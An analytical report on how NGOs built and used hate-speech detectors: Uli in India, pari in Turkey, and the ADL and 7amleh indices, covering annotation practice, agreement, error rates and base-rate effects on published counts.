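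### Sixteen annotators and 23,000 tweets

Twenty people started labelling and sixteen finished, six for Hindi and five each for Tamil and Indian English. Most were active in gender and sexual rights work and had experienced abuse or worked with people who had. At least a third came from Muslim or Dalit backgrounds (Dalits are at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy). All but one, who asked to remain anonymous, are named as authors of the paper.

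The team collected 1.3 million tweets by searching for slurs that activists had contributed, posts by known abusers and replies to prominent women. Most of the tweets were not abusive. The team then scored them with existing hate-speech models and sampled across the whole range of scores, including the middle, where the models' predictions were uncertain. The final dataset has 7,638 English, 7,714 Hindi and 7,914 Tamil posts.

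The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. The other columns give the macro-F1 of XLM-T, the better of the two models the researchers fine-tuned.

| Language | Question | Agreement | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Undirected abuse | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| English | Directed abuse | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| English | Explicit language | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Undirected abuse | 0.40 | 0.74 |
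| Hindi | Directed abuse | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | Explicit language | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | Undirected abuse | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | Directed abuse | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Tamil | Explicit language | 0.72 | 0.90 |

In every language, the annotators agreed least on directed abuse, where they had to imagine a recipient. The Tamil group agreed most, but Arora and colleagues do not know whether this was because of its members, its reading of the guidelines, or the slightly different way the team had chosen the Tamil posts. The other model, IndicBERT, scored between 0.37 and 0.79, although its developers had trained it specifically on Indian languages. XLM-T's training on Twitter data seems to have helped more.

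About 80% of the posts had only one annotator each. The researchers trained the models on these posts and tested them against the majority label on posts with several annotators. They published each annotator's labels separately, so anyone who objects to the majority vote can combine the labels differently.

### From classifier to word list

Tattle and the Centre launched Uli as a free browser plug-in in July 2022. According to Tattle's *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli* (2022), the plug-in searched the page for exact and near matches to slurs and blurred them. To find near matches, it counted the single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. "M4gpie" is one change away from "magpie", the invented slur for Orvans, so a tool that allows one change would blur both the misspelling and the name "Maggie".

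The matching happened on the user's own computer. The trained classifier needed more computing power, so users who chose to switch it on had to send tweets to Tattle's server. Users could also save a screenshot of an abusive tweet as evidence for the platform or the police.

Within a year, Tattle had switched off the hiding of whole tweets to save staff time and computing resources, and extended the blurring of words to all websites. The team had partly anticipated this in its January 2022 newsletter, predicting that the features without machine learning would "keep the plug-in alive" until the team had worked out how to model context. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) admits that the tool did not fit how people used social media, mostly through phone apps, where a browser plug-in does not work.

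DW Akademie reported 80 downloads of Tattle's browser extension Uli in its first months. The Chrome store later listed 54 users and the Firefox store nine, so Uli's direct effect on Indian social media must be close to zero.

The word list spread further than the plug-in. It began with more than 500 terms, including some English ones from Hatebase. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), which supported the work, the list had grown to over 600 entries by April 2024 and added Malayalam. Activists and feminist organisations had also described each word's meaning, use and severity, and noted whether the people it targets have reclaimed it. Tattle's *Updates with Project Tag* records that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, used the list to find gendered hate speech on YouTube and Koo, an Indian rival of Twitter. Since January 2025, users have been able to download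 approved words that others contributed.

In *The Making of Hover-For-Metadata*, George (2025) recalls that blurring also unintentionally drew readers' attention to slurs, because the black patch stood out on an otherwise ordinary page. Tattle later let users hover over a word to read about it, which fits the project's current emphasis on education. Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) reports that more than 500 people attended its workshops on abusive language over six months, far more than the plug-in's known users.

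### Asking the public instead

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, tested the opposite approach in India. In the pilot study, *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (2024), Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues propose that a representative sample of the public should label political posts, and that all platforms in a country should train on those labels. Instead of choosing a definition, their annotators chose whether to remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people.

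The pilot was far from representative. Of the 17 people who labelled 333 tweets, 12 were men, 10 lived in West Bengal, and all had or were getting a university education. A group of 20 labelled 355 memes.

Annotators agreed unanimously on 39 tweets. On 109 tweets and 207 memes, at least one person wanted to remove what another wanted to promote. This measure exaggerates the conflict, since one unusual answer among eleven or more is enough for an item to be counted. Still, the people in the pilot had no shared view of what should be removed.

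Chakraborti and colleagues want to keep this disagreement as information. A classifier could predict how the public would split on a post, and platforms could be more lenient where opinion is divided, to keep political debates open. This makes sense for a rude post about a tax. But if a post calls Orvans magpies, most of the sample may see a remark about birds while the few Orvans in it see an insult. The split then reflects who knows that the word is an insult, and leniency favours the people who don't.

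### What lived experience adds and what it leaves out

The best argument for annotators from targeted groups is that they can recognise such insults when others may not. Dharini Priscilla, who worked on Uli's Tamil list, said that many Tamil slurs change from one city to the next. Some evidence suggests that this knowledge also improves detectors. Arora and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels did better than those trained on amateurs' labels.

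Low agreement among community labellers is a weaker objection to using them than it seems. Uli's activists often disagreed, but so did the public in the Indian pilot and Amnesty's volunteers. None of these projects had insiders and outsiders label the same posts under the same guidelines, so we can't tell from their scores which group is more consistent. An NGO could test this by having both groups label the same few hundred posts before committing its budget.

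The annotators' narrow viewpoint is a bigger problem. Uli's annotators were mostly urban activists, and they counted "general backlash against feminist principles" as gendered abuse. The project's examples of undirected abuse include a tweet complaining of false accusations and calling for the repeal of Section 498A, India's law against cruelty to wives. Many feminists would find the tweet hostile, but it is also an opinion about a law. A woman can reasonably hide such tweets from her own screen, but a platform that deleted them for everybody would be taking sides in a political dispute.

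The same labels can be right for a personal filter and wrong for removal, which matters to anyone reusing Uli's data. Users can add words, and Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) says they can also ask the team to take a word off the common list. It gives "slut" as an example of a word some feminists have reclaimed.

XtremeSpeech has the reverse problem. Its fact-checkers were trained to be objective, but they knew the affected communities through their work, not necessarily as members. Both Kenyan fact-checkers were men, and they judged nearly 400 passages aimed at women. A project that says it has consulted "the community" should state who took part, as both of these projects did.

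Communities also had less say than the word "participatory" suggests. *To think of interdisciplinarity as intercurrence* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2023), written by two members of the Uli team, describes long arguments about whose view of abuse should count. But whether to build a machine-learning tool at all was settled from the start, because the team had a timeline and had to answer to its funders. That question would have been worth asking, since the classifier was gone within a year.

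### The cost to annotators

People who have suffered abuse may find it especially painful to read thousands of abusive posts. One Uli annotator left halfway through because the content disturbed her. Another, Shivani Yadav, told DW Akademie that what bothered her most was how desensitised she had become. This may also have affected her labels, since someone who no longer notices milder abuse will presumably stop marking it.

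Uli protected annotators mainly by letting them skip any question or leave the project at any time without breaking a contract. The team also gave some posts to extra annotators in case somebody left. As a result of these freedoms, none of the three languages reached the planned 8,000 posts. That seems a fair tradeoff, and an NGO can plan for it by recruiting more people than it needs.

XtremeSpeech hired fact-checkers who already saw hateful material at work, which may have made it less shocking. But the two Kenyans collected about 2,600 passages each on average, and labelled 1,250 more for the agreement check. The project paid €1.50 for each new passage and €1 for each one relabelled, so fact-checkers earned more by finding more hate. The paper's ethics statement warns readers that the data may be shocking but mentions no support for the people who gathered it, whereas Umati had offered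 its monitors counselling.

Uli also paid by the number of posts, and Arora and colleagues write that there is little guidance on what to pay experts for such work. In 2023, Tattle began to consider charging companies for the word list and sharing the income with its contributors. Tattle argued that platforms should have developed such lists themselves, as they had for English.

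## The Hrant Dink Foundation's detector in Turkey, 2020 to 2026

Uli's team worked out what counted as abuse while its annotators were labelling it, but the Hrant Dink Foundation in Istanbul gave its university partners a set of categories it had already used for years. The foundation is named after a Turkish-Armenian newspaper editor whom a gunman murdered in 2007. According to its *ASULIS Discourse, Dialogue, Democracy Laboratory*, the foundation has run a project called Media Watch on Hate Speech since 2009, which looks for prejudice in the news, above all against ethnic and religious groups. With researchers from Boğaziçi University and Sabancı University, it turned this work into pari, a public tool that checks texts in Turkish and Arabic.

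### From press categories to a guideline for tweets

The first training data were press articles that the foundation had annotated. A Boğaziçi thesis, *Detecting Hate Speech in Turkish Texts*, describes a detector trained on them. Uludoğan, Yüksel and colleagues (2024) then built a corpus of print articles and a second detector, described in *Detecting Hate Speech in Turkish Print Media*. Because most detectors neglect the target of the speech, theirs uses linguistic knowledge about the groups under attack.

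For tweets, the partners adapted the foundation's categories into the guideline below. The examples and severity scores come from *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (2025), in which three Sabancı researchers, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, studied 11,021 project tweets. The last column is the average severity, from 0 to 10, given by annotators who chose that category.

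| Category | What it covers | Example | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hate speech | Everything else | | 0.15 |
| Discriminatory discourse | Treating a community as less entitled to rights or benefits | "Syrians should not vote" | 4.59 |
| Exaggeration, generalisation, attribution, distortion | Blaming a whole group for single events, or twisting facts about it | "Syrians live in our country for free" | 4.94 |
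| Symbolisation | Using an identity itself as an insult | "They spoke like Armenians" | 5.01 |
| Swearing, insult, defamation, dehumanisation | Direct contempt for a community | "Barbaric and immoral French" | 5.81 |
| Threat of enmity, war, attack, murder or harm | Hostile or warlike statements about a community | "Greece is playing with fire; one night we could arrive unexpectedly" | 6.26 |

An outsider would be most likely to leave out the symbolisation category. "They spoke like Armenians" is an insult that assumes there is something wrong with being Armenian. A word list would miss it because it contains no slur, and the people it criticises may not be Armenian. Umati's monitors would also have discarded it, because it neither calls for harm nor contains one of Benesch's hallmarks.

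The annotators argued a great deal about discriminatory discourse, such as "Orvans should not vote", which calls for taking away a right without insulting anyone. A 2023 contest on Turkish tweets had no separate category for such statements, and the partners added one later. The foundation says pari recognises four types of hate speech and, separately, discriminatory discourse. But when the Sabancı researchers reduced the categories to a yes-or-no label, they counted discriminatory discourse as hate speech. The tweet about Orvans would therefore count as hate speech in their statistics but not under the foundation's definition, so figures from the two may not be directly comparable.

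The guideline combines prescriptive and descriptive labelling. Annotators had to follow written definitions when choosing categories but got no rules for the severity score. Their scores ranged from 0 to 10 for every category except "no hate speech", so the averages in the table are a poor guide to any single tweet. Dehghan and colleagues consider the score a fast but coarse alternative to labelling by category.

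During the work, the partners added examples to the guideline for categories that confused annotators, and instructions for tweets that attack several groups or express hatred covertly. The Hrant Dink Foundation's *Utilizing AI Against Hate Speech* (2025), a free 72-page guide, contains the labelling rules and an account of how the partners built the tool.

### Settling disagreements by formula

Most of the annotators were university students from different fields, trained by the project. Three annotators labelled each tweet and could choose more than one category. The foundation does not state how many belonged to the targeted communities, whereas Uli's team described its annotators' backgrounds. These communities seem to have influenced the project mainly through the foundation and its definitions.

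Dehghan and colleagues settled disagreements between annotators by counting votes rather than holding meetings, which take time and can still end without agreement. If one annotator marks a tweet as harmless, another as both symbolisation and insult, and the third as both insult and threat, insult wins with two votes. About 10% of tweets had no clear winner when the only choice was hateful or not, and about 13% when all six labels were available.

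The researchers compared several ways of breaking these ties, including using the mildest label, the most severe one or the average. To calculate an average, they numbered the categories from 0 to 5 in the order of the table, though they acknowledged that the order does not hold for every tweet. Averaging can produce a label that no annotator chose. For example, if one annotator chooses "no hate speech" (0), one "insult" (4) and one "threat" (5), the average is 3, which is symbolisation.

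The yes-or-no version has a similar problem because every category an annotator ticks counts as a vote. If two people consider a tweet harmless and the third marks it as both an insult and a threat, the result is a 2–2 tie. The paper also proposes a weighted count that splits each person's single vote among the categories they choose. Under that count, the two people who saw no hate speech would have a majority.

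Many projects avoid these problems by dropping disputed tweets, but this makes their detectors look better than they are. The Sabancı models scored consistently lower on a test set that included majority decisions than on one with only unanimous labels. The disputed tweets were also useful for training, as the best yes-or-no model learned from all the tweets, with ties going to the milder label.

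### Datasets and contests

Sabancı researchers had already published two sets of Turkish tweets in 2022, one of 1,278 tweets about refugees and one about Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. The 2023 contest offered 4,683 tweets about refugees and 2,240 about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a survey of hate-speech datasets.

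The partners ran a second contest in 2024, in which teams trained their models on the same tweets and the organisers scored them on new ones. *Overview of the Hate Speech Detection in Turkish and Arabic Tweets* (Uludoğan, Dehghan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33 teams registered and 10 took part. All 10 used fine-tuned versions of BERT. The table shows the two best Turkish systems and the best Arabic one, with percentages calculated from the organisers' counts.

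| System | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, first place | 388 of 537 (72%) | 177 of 1,755 (10%) | 69% |
| Turkish, second place | 345 of 537 (64%) | 105 of 1,755 (6%) | 77% |
| Arabic, first place | 37 of 52 (71%) | 16 of 470 (3%) | 70% |

The organisers ranked the teams by F1, which was 0.696 for the Turkish winner and 0.689 for the runner-up. Despite the similar scores, the winner finds more hate, while the runner-up raises far fewer false alarms and would suit an NGO that files complaints.

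The Arabic result is surprisingly good, since the teams had only 860 training tweets, of which 82 were hateful. Uludoğan and colleagues write that the Turkish set was three times larger, but by their own counts it was more than ten times larger. They attribute the Arabic result to the language models' earlier training on large amounts of Arabic text. But the test set had only 52 hateful Arabic tweets, so each one changes the share detected by about two percentage points. All the Arabic tweets were about refugees, so the result may not hold for other targets of hate speech.

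The data also changed between the two contests. The 2024 training set had 2,240 tweets on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the same number as the 2023 set, so the organisers probably reused the old tweets and collected new ones for the test. Hateful tweets made up 39% of these training tweets but only 13% of the test tweets, even though the same institutions were studying the same topic.

### pari and its error rates

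The foundation released its detector, pari, in 2025. The name means "equal" in Latin and "good" in Armenian. Anyone can paste in a single text, and professional members can upload a spreadsheet of many texts. The developers trained the model on tweets and on material from ten years of the foundation's press monitoring. The EU and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, funded the project. The Hrant Dink Foundation hopes that pari will partly automate the kind of monitoring it does. Unlike the Finnish NGOs, it owns its detector and will probably use it.

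It reports the following results:

| Language | Test items | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 2,189 | 17% | 15% | 85% |
| Arabic | 499 | 6% | 27% | 80% |

The table does not show what these are percentages of. They are consistent with rates within each class, meaning that pari wrongly flags 17% of harmless texts and misses 15% of hateful ones. They cannot be shares of all test items, because errors of 17% and 15% would leave only 68% of the Turkish items correct. If they are rates within each class, at least half of the Turkish test items must have been hateful for the accuracy to round to 85%. The Arabic accuracy of 80% would require about two thirds of the Arabic items to be hateful.

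The 17% could also be the share of flags that were wrong. In that case, the accuracy implies that pari wrongly flags about 15% of harmless Turkish texts, which would barely change the calculations below.

The Arabic false-positive rate is less certain. If two thirds of the 499 items were hateful, only about 166 were harmless, and a 6% rate means the detector wrongly flagged about ten of them. A few more mistakes would have changed the rate noticeably.

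### What happens when hate is rare

Both tests contained far more hate than ordinary social media traffic does. Suppose an NGO runs pari on 10,000 Turkish posts, of which 2% are hateful. Pari catches 85% of the 200 hateful posts, which is 170. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 9,800 harmless posts, which is 1,666. Of the 1,836 flagged posts, only about 9% are hateful. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

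| Share of posts that are hateful | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17 | 3 | 1,697 | 1% |
| 2% | 170 | 30 | 1,666 | 9% |
| 10% | 850 | 150 | 1,530 | 36% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 750 | 850 | 83% |

The first row uses roughly the share of hateful posts that the Finnish lawyers found among candidates' posts, and the share in the last row is close to that in pari's own test. The detector's error rates are the same in every row. For half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 2%, pari would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.7% of harmless posts, a tenth of its current rate. At the same base rate, the Arabic version would do better, with about 20% of its flags right, but it would miss 54 of the 200 hateful posts.

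The error rates can also be used to correct a raw count:

estimated share of hateful posts = (share flagged − 0.17) / (0.85 − 0.17)

In the 2% example, pari flags 18.36% of the posts. Subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.0136, and dividing by 0.68 gives 0.02, the correct answer. But this works only if the false-positive rate is exactly 17%. If it were 16%, the same share of flagged posts would mean that 3.4% were hateful, and if it were 18%, only 0.5%. The Turkish test contained at most about 1,100 harmless items, so chance alone could easily put the measured false-positive rate off by a point or two. An apparent doubling of hate speech from one month to the next could therefore reflect only a small change in the kind of harmless posts people write. At a base rate of 10%, the same one-point errors give estimates of 8.7% and 11.3%, which is much less serious.

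An organisation that wants to know the base rate has to label a random sample, which can take a lot of work. *HateDay* (2024) recruited three annotators for each language or country, including Turkish, tested them until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.7, and had each label 20,000 randomly chosen tweets. A smaller sample would do for an NGO, but at a base rate of 2%, 500 posts would contain only about ten hateful ones.

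### Finding the hateful words

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show staff which part of a long post to look at. Şeker, Uludoğan and colleagues (2025), in *HATECAT-TR*, therefore marked 4,465 hateful passages in 2,981 of the foundation's tweets. OpenAI's GPT-4o first marked passages and chose a category for each. Two reviewers then corrected its annotations on every tweet, and a third person settled substantial disagreements.

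The final data include 1,530 of GPT-4o's drafts unchanged, about half, which saved a lot of work. But both reviewers started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement. Even so, the F1 between them was only 0.50 when both the hateful words and the category had to match, compared with 0.77 for the words alone. Agreement was highest for threats (0.66) and lowest for symbolisation (0.29). This suggests that symbolisation, the foundation's most distinctive category, is also the one a classifier is least likely to learn.

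The next table shows how well several models found the passages, and how well they did when they also had to name the category.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, passages | F1, with category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| TurkishBERTweet, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), a few examples in the prompt | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
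| Llama 3.3 (70B), no examples | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | unusable output |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

BERTurk, a BERT model trained on Turkish text, did best despite being much smaller than the largest model in the table, and an NGO can run it cheaply on its own computer. But it had learned from about 2,700 labelled tweets, while the 70B Llama model had only a prompt. Its advantage may not extend far beyond Turkish. *Benchmarking Hate Speech Detection in Azerbaijani with Turkish Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Alizada and Dubossarsky, 2026) found that good results in Turkish do not reliably carry over to closely related Azerbaijani.

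The models' lower scores are not comparable with the reviewers' 0.77. The reviewers got credit for every character both had marked, while a model apparently had to find the exact beginning and end of a passage. The test tweets were also the easier ones, because the researchers chose them from those on which the two reviewers had agreed.

BERTurk's typical mistakes included missing "We threw the Greeks into the sea", which refers to the war of 1919–1922 and can be read as patriotic history. It also missed a call for DNA tests to reveal which politicians carry Jewish, Greek or Armenian genes, and "pzvnk", a swear word without its vowels. A word list can easily fix the last mistake, but catching the first two requires knowledge of Turkish history and politics.

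*Hate Speech Detection in Turkish and Arabic* (Dehghan, Uludoğan and colleagues, 2026) combines this earlier work. Its Turkish data covers refugees, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Greeks, LGBTI+ people and a group of ethnic and religious communities, but its Arabic data still covers only refugees. The researchers trained BERT models to predict a post's category, severity and target and to mark its hateful passages. Monitors could use these separate outputs to read threats first, or to send posts about Alevis to someone who knows that community.

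### Sarcasm

The Hrant Dink Foundation's *Methodology* lists irony and missing context among pari's unsolved problems. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), two researchers at Sabancı, measured how much sarcasm impairs Turkish hate-speech detectors. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a discussion site where users write short comments under a shared title. Three annotators labelled each entry for hate speech and sarcasm, then met to discuss their disagreements. They reached consensus on all but five entries, so meetings can work well when there are few annotators and a few hundred texts.

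In one entry, under a title about Syrians "invading" an Istanbul beach, the writer calls the refugees brothers who got tired during the war and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The words are kind, but the annotators labelled the entry hateful because the writer means the opposite. In another entry, under a title about whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, the writer answers that taxi and minibus drivers do, which is sarcastic but harmless.

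Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained BERTurk and a multilingual model on two existing sets of Turkish tweets, one of them from Sabancı's work. These models missed more of the hateful entries when the entries were sarcastic. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which were given a definition of hate speech but no training examples, still found most of the sarcastic hate but flagged many more harmless jokes as hateful. An NGO that switched from the trained models to these two would therefore miss fewer hateful posts but get more false alarms.

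Both general-purpose models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better, as newer models did on HateCheck in English. Metin and Keküllüoğlu did not test pari, but it was also trained on labelled tweets and may well share the trained models' weakness. The entries came from titles where hostility was likely, and just over half were hateful by design, so the results show how sarcasm changes a detector's errors but not how often those errors occur on the site.

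### Uses that pari's errors allow

The safest use is checking a single text, which is open to all members. A journalist who pastes in an article and gets a warning can reread it and decide, and she loses only a minute if the warning is wrong. But an editor who refused to publish anything that pari flags would block about one harmless text in six, and a text that passes may still contain sarcasm or a patriotic reference to the expulsion of Greeks.

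Pari can also help monitors decide what to read. If 2% of posts were hateful, monitors would read about 11 flagged posts to find each hateful one, compared with 50 posts chosen at random. The 2024 contest's test tweets came from selected topics, and 23% were hateful. In a stream with that much hate, about 60% of pari's flags would be correct if its error rates stayed the same.

Pari should not be used to remove posts or report people to the police unless somebody reads each post first. At a base rate of 2%, ten of every eleven people it flagged would have written nothing hateful. The Finnish project faced a political backlash even though its staff read the posts, and an organisation that defends minorities would have a lot to lose by wrongly accusing that many people.

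Comparing groups is risky even with corrected counts, because pari's published error rates are not broken down by target group. The training data are probably uneven as well. HATECAT-TR contains 1,015 tweets about Greeks, 52 about Kurds and 46 about LGBTI+ people. Its counts imply that it has none about refugees, although the paper names them among the eight groups it covers. A detector trained on few attacks on Kurds may miss more of them, and a chart based on its flags would then understate how often Kurds are attacked. The foundation could check this by labelling a few hundred posts about each group and publishing each group's error rates.

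## The ADL and 7amleh detectors, 2017 to 2025

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) and 7amleh built detectors to collect evidence against social media companies, whereas the Hrant Dink Foundation built pari mainly to help with its own monitoring. The ADL, an American organisation founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism, looks for hatred of Jews. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that works from Haifa and Ramallah, looks for hatred of Palestinians. Both have to label posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where people disagree about which statements are hateful and which are political opinions.

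### The Online Hate Index

In April 2017, ADL staff met researchers from D-Lab, a social science centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and planned a detector for hate speech of all kinds. ADL's *Online Hate Index* describes the first phase. The team chose Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, because it contains ordinary conversation as well as hate that volunteer moderators leave up. They downloaded about 80,000 comments from two months in which they expected hostility to immigrants, one after Donald Trump announced he was running for president and the other after a debate in October 2016. ADL dates the announcement to June 2016, but Trump made it in June 2015, so it is unclear which year the first month's comments came from.

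Ten students with varied backgrounds labelled the comments, using a codebook based on a definition from an academic encyclopedia. They judged 289 of 7,619 comments hateful, or 3.8%. The model matched the students' labels 85% of the time, but a program that labelled all 7,619 comments as not hateful would have matched them 96% of the time. ADL does not state how many hateful comments the test contained, so we can learn little from the 85% about whether the model worked.

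The word most strongly associated with hate was "Jew". ADL took this as a sign that the model reflected ADL's own experience of antisemitism. But a model that learns this association may also flag harmless comments about Jews. *Algorithms Against Antisemitism* (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024) found this problem in Google's Perspective. Among comments that experts had labelled as not antisemitic, the median "identity attack" score was 0.59 for those containing words such as "Jew" or "Israel" and 0.15 for the rest.

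### The antisemitism classifier

ADL then narrowed the project to antisemitism and restricted labelling of the new examples to its own experts and volunteers who identified as Jewish. The volunteers had live training and at least two practice rounds, and could leave at any time. At least three people judged each text, and the majority decided the label. ADL gave the labellers an expert guide but also encouraged them to rely on their own judgment and experience. This mixes prescriptive and descriptive labelling, which Röttger and colleagues advise projects to keep apart.

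ADL's *How Platforms Rate on Hate* describes the first use of the classifier, on posts from one week in August 2021. The sample was 4.4 million English tweets, a random 1% of the total, and 39.9 million Reddit comments, nearly all of those in English. The classifier picked out possibly antisemitic posts, and three volunteers reviewed all the selected tweets and a sample of the selected comments. At least three ADL experts then checked the posts the volunteers had confirmed. A post counted only if at least two volunteers and two experts considered it antisemitic.

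The final count was 274 tweets and 199 Reddit comments. ADL estimated that Twitter carried about 27,400 antisemitic tweets that week, or 62 per million, and Reddit about 50 antisemitic comments per million. It concluded that the rate on Twitter was 25% higher. With only 274 tweets, chance alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The classifier may also have recognised antisemitism better on one site than on the other.

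ADL did not publish the classifier's precision or the number of posts it passed to the volunteers, which would have allowed others to calculate the precision. Because antisemitic tweets were so rare, the project depended on human review. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless tweet in a thousand would have produced about 4,400 false alarms, compared with 274 antisemitic tweets. After two rounds of review, the final list is probably a reliable record of what ADL considers antisemitic.

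ADL estimates the classifier's recall at about half, meaning there was roughly twice as much antisemitism as it found, but does not explain how it measured this. Measuring recall directly would take a lot of work, because even at twice the estimated rate, somebody would have to read about 8,000 random tweets to find an antisemitic one.

### What stayed online

ADL's researchers went back three times to see whether the posts were still up.

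| Time of check | Tweets still up | Reddit comments still up |
|---|---|---|
| After 27 days | 216 of 274 (79%) | 147 of 199 (74%) |
| 10 November, just before ADL reported the posts | 192 (70%) | 145 (73%) |
| One week after ADL reported them | 157 (57%) | 112 (56%) |

When ADL launched the index in February 2022, it announced that Twitter and Reddit had failed to remove about three out of four posts. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, promised to use the tool to hold platforms accountable (ADL, 2022). The finding covers only the explicit antisemitism that the classifier could recognise.

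Twitter's enforcement may have been weaker than the table suggests. Users had deleted about 44 of the 58 tweets that were missing after 27 days, though Twitter may have required some of these deletions. On Reddit, moderators had removed most of the missing comments.

After ADL reported the remaining posts, fewer than a quarter disappeared within a week. ADL said the companies may have enforced their rules badly or may have disagreed with it about which posts broke them. Its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

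ADL's claim that antisemitic tweets potentially reached 130 million people in that week is much weaker. ADL added up the followers of the accounts whose tweets were still online, about 1.3 million, and multiplied by 100 because it had a 1% sample. One account with about 340,000 followers accounted for a quarter of the total. The calculation assumes that Twitter had a hundred such accounts and that no two of them shared a follower.

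ADL used the classifier again after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By then it could no longer get random samples, so it searched for posts containing any of 20 very common English words, according to ADL's *Online Antisemitism Increased After Hamas Attack*. ADL's website still presents the index as a set of classifiers for hatred of marginalised groups, but it describes only the antisemitism classifier and does not state when ADL last used it.

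### The Violence Indicator

7amleh had for years published an annual index of racism and incitement in Hebrew, based on monitoring particular words. Its *Index of Racism and Incitement 2022* counts 685,000 items. In October 2023, shortly after the war in Gaza began, the organisation introduced the Violence Indicator, a language model that flags Hebrew posts.

An Arabic version followed in July 2024 and flagged about 261,000 items from that year, nearly half of them gender-based. 7amleh (2024) presented it as a way to combat threats within Palestinian society. The launch statement does not mention hatred of Jews or Israelis, so the Arabic version does not seem to be a counterpart to the Hebrew one.

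7amleh has published little about how it trained the models. Qadi (2026) writes in *Hashtag Palestine 2025* that the organisation's own team labelled the data, but does not say how many posts they labelled, what instructions they had or how often they agreed. *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT* (Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues), which 7amleh's director co-wrote, describes a Hebrew corpus labelled by Arabic-Hebrew bilinguals but does not mention the Violence Indicator.

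*Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025) gives the only error figure, an estimated accuracy of 84%. It does not describe the test or give precision, recall or a false-positive rate. Its 2024 total of 12,482,041 violent or hateful items consists of the models' predictions, without human review.

An accuracy of 84% means that the models were wrong about 16% of all the posts they judged, but 7amleh has not published how many posts they judged. If they judged 20 million, they made 3.2 million errors, and about 9.3 million of the flagged items would be correct even if every error was a false alarm. If they judged 50 million, they made 8 million errors, and as few as 4.5 million of the flagged items might be correct.

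### A count that fell by 99%

The published totals for Hebrew depend heavily on how many posts 7amleh collected.

| Period | Items flagged | Share on X |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 10 million | About 75% |
| 2024 | 12,482,041 | 79% |
| 2025 | 125,947 | 90% |

The war continued for much of 2025, so a real fall of 99% is implausible. Qadi does not explain the drop, but the most likely reason is that 7amleh collected far fewer posts. Salahat and Qadi had written that X changed its rules on data access in January 2024 and that rising costs affected collection from September. The categories also changed, with a new "geographic" category in 2025. The models attributed 70% of the items to political motives in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

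The first weeks of the war show the same problem. 7amleh (2023) reported 103,000 items between 7 and 18 October, about six a minute. 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* (2024) gives an average of 23 a minute for the period after 7 October. The earlier figure came from only 120,000 collected posts. The model flagged 86% of them, which could mean that the search was very precise or that the model flagged too readily.

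Salahat and Qadi warn readers not to interpret fluctuations since January 2024 as a decrease in hate speech. The same caution should apply to increases, but 7amleh called the 2024 total an "alarming increase".

### What 7amleh used the counts to argue

7amleh used its counts to argue that platforms neglect Hebrew. An earlier review by Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, had found that Meta had no working classifiers for hate speech in Hebrew. 7amleh asked companies for effective Hebrew classifiers, more reviewers who speak Hebrew, independent human rights assessments and regular talks with Palestinian civil society. These requests would be reasonable whether the true count was 12 million or 4 million.

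The comparison between platforms needs more accurate figures, because Salahat and Qadi collected posts differently on each. They note that 79% of the items were on X, although 87% of Israeli users are on Facebook and only 37% are on X, and conclude that X does not moderate violent Hebrew content at all. But they searched X for hateful words and hashtags, which finds a higher proportion of hate however strict the moderators are. On Facebook, they followed hundreds of pages and collected the comments. 7amleh also did not check later, as ADL did, which posts the platforms had removed.

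Salahat and Qadi do not describe any step that checks whether the target of a post is Palestinian. The most frequent words in the flagged posts include insults such as "idiot" and "liar", which Israelis also use against each other. The search terms for a separate count of 8,484 posts against Palestinian residents of Jerusalem included "Jews from Jerusalem" and "the Old City", so some of these posts may have been about Jews.

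7amleh's cases from users are better evidence about individual posts. People submit reports through its observatory, 7or, and staff check them before sending some to the platforms. In December 2024, 7amleh documented 328 cases of harmful content this way, while the model flagged 367,756 items, according to its *361 violations against Palestinian Digital Rights* (2024). In 2025, 7amleh sent the platforms 1,271 of the 2,910 cases of harmful content submitted to it.

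In May 2026, 7amleh launched a new monitoring tool, based on large language models, for Arabic and Hebrew. Its announcement (7amleh, 2026) includes no error rates.

### The IHRA definition and its critics

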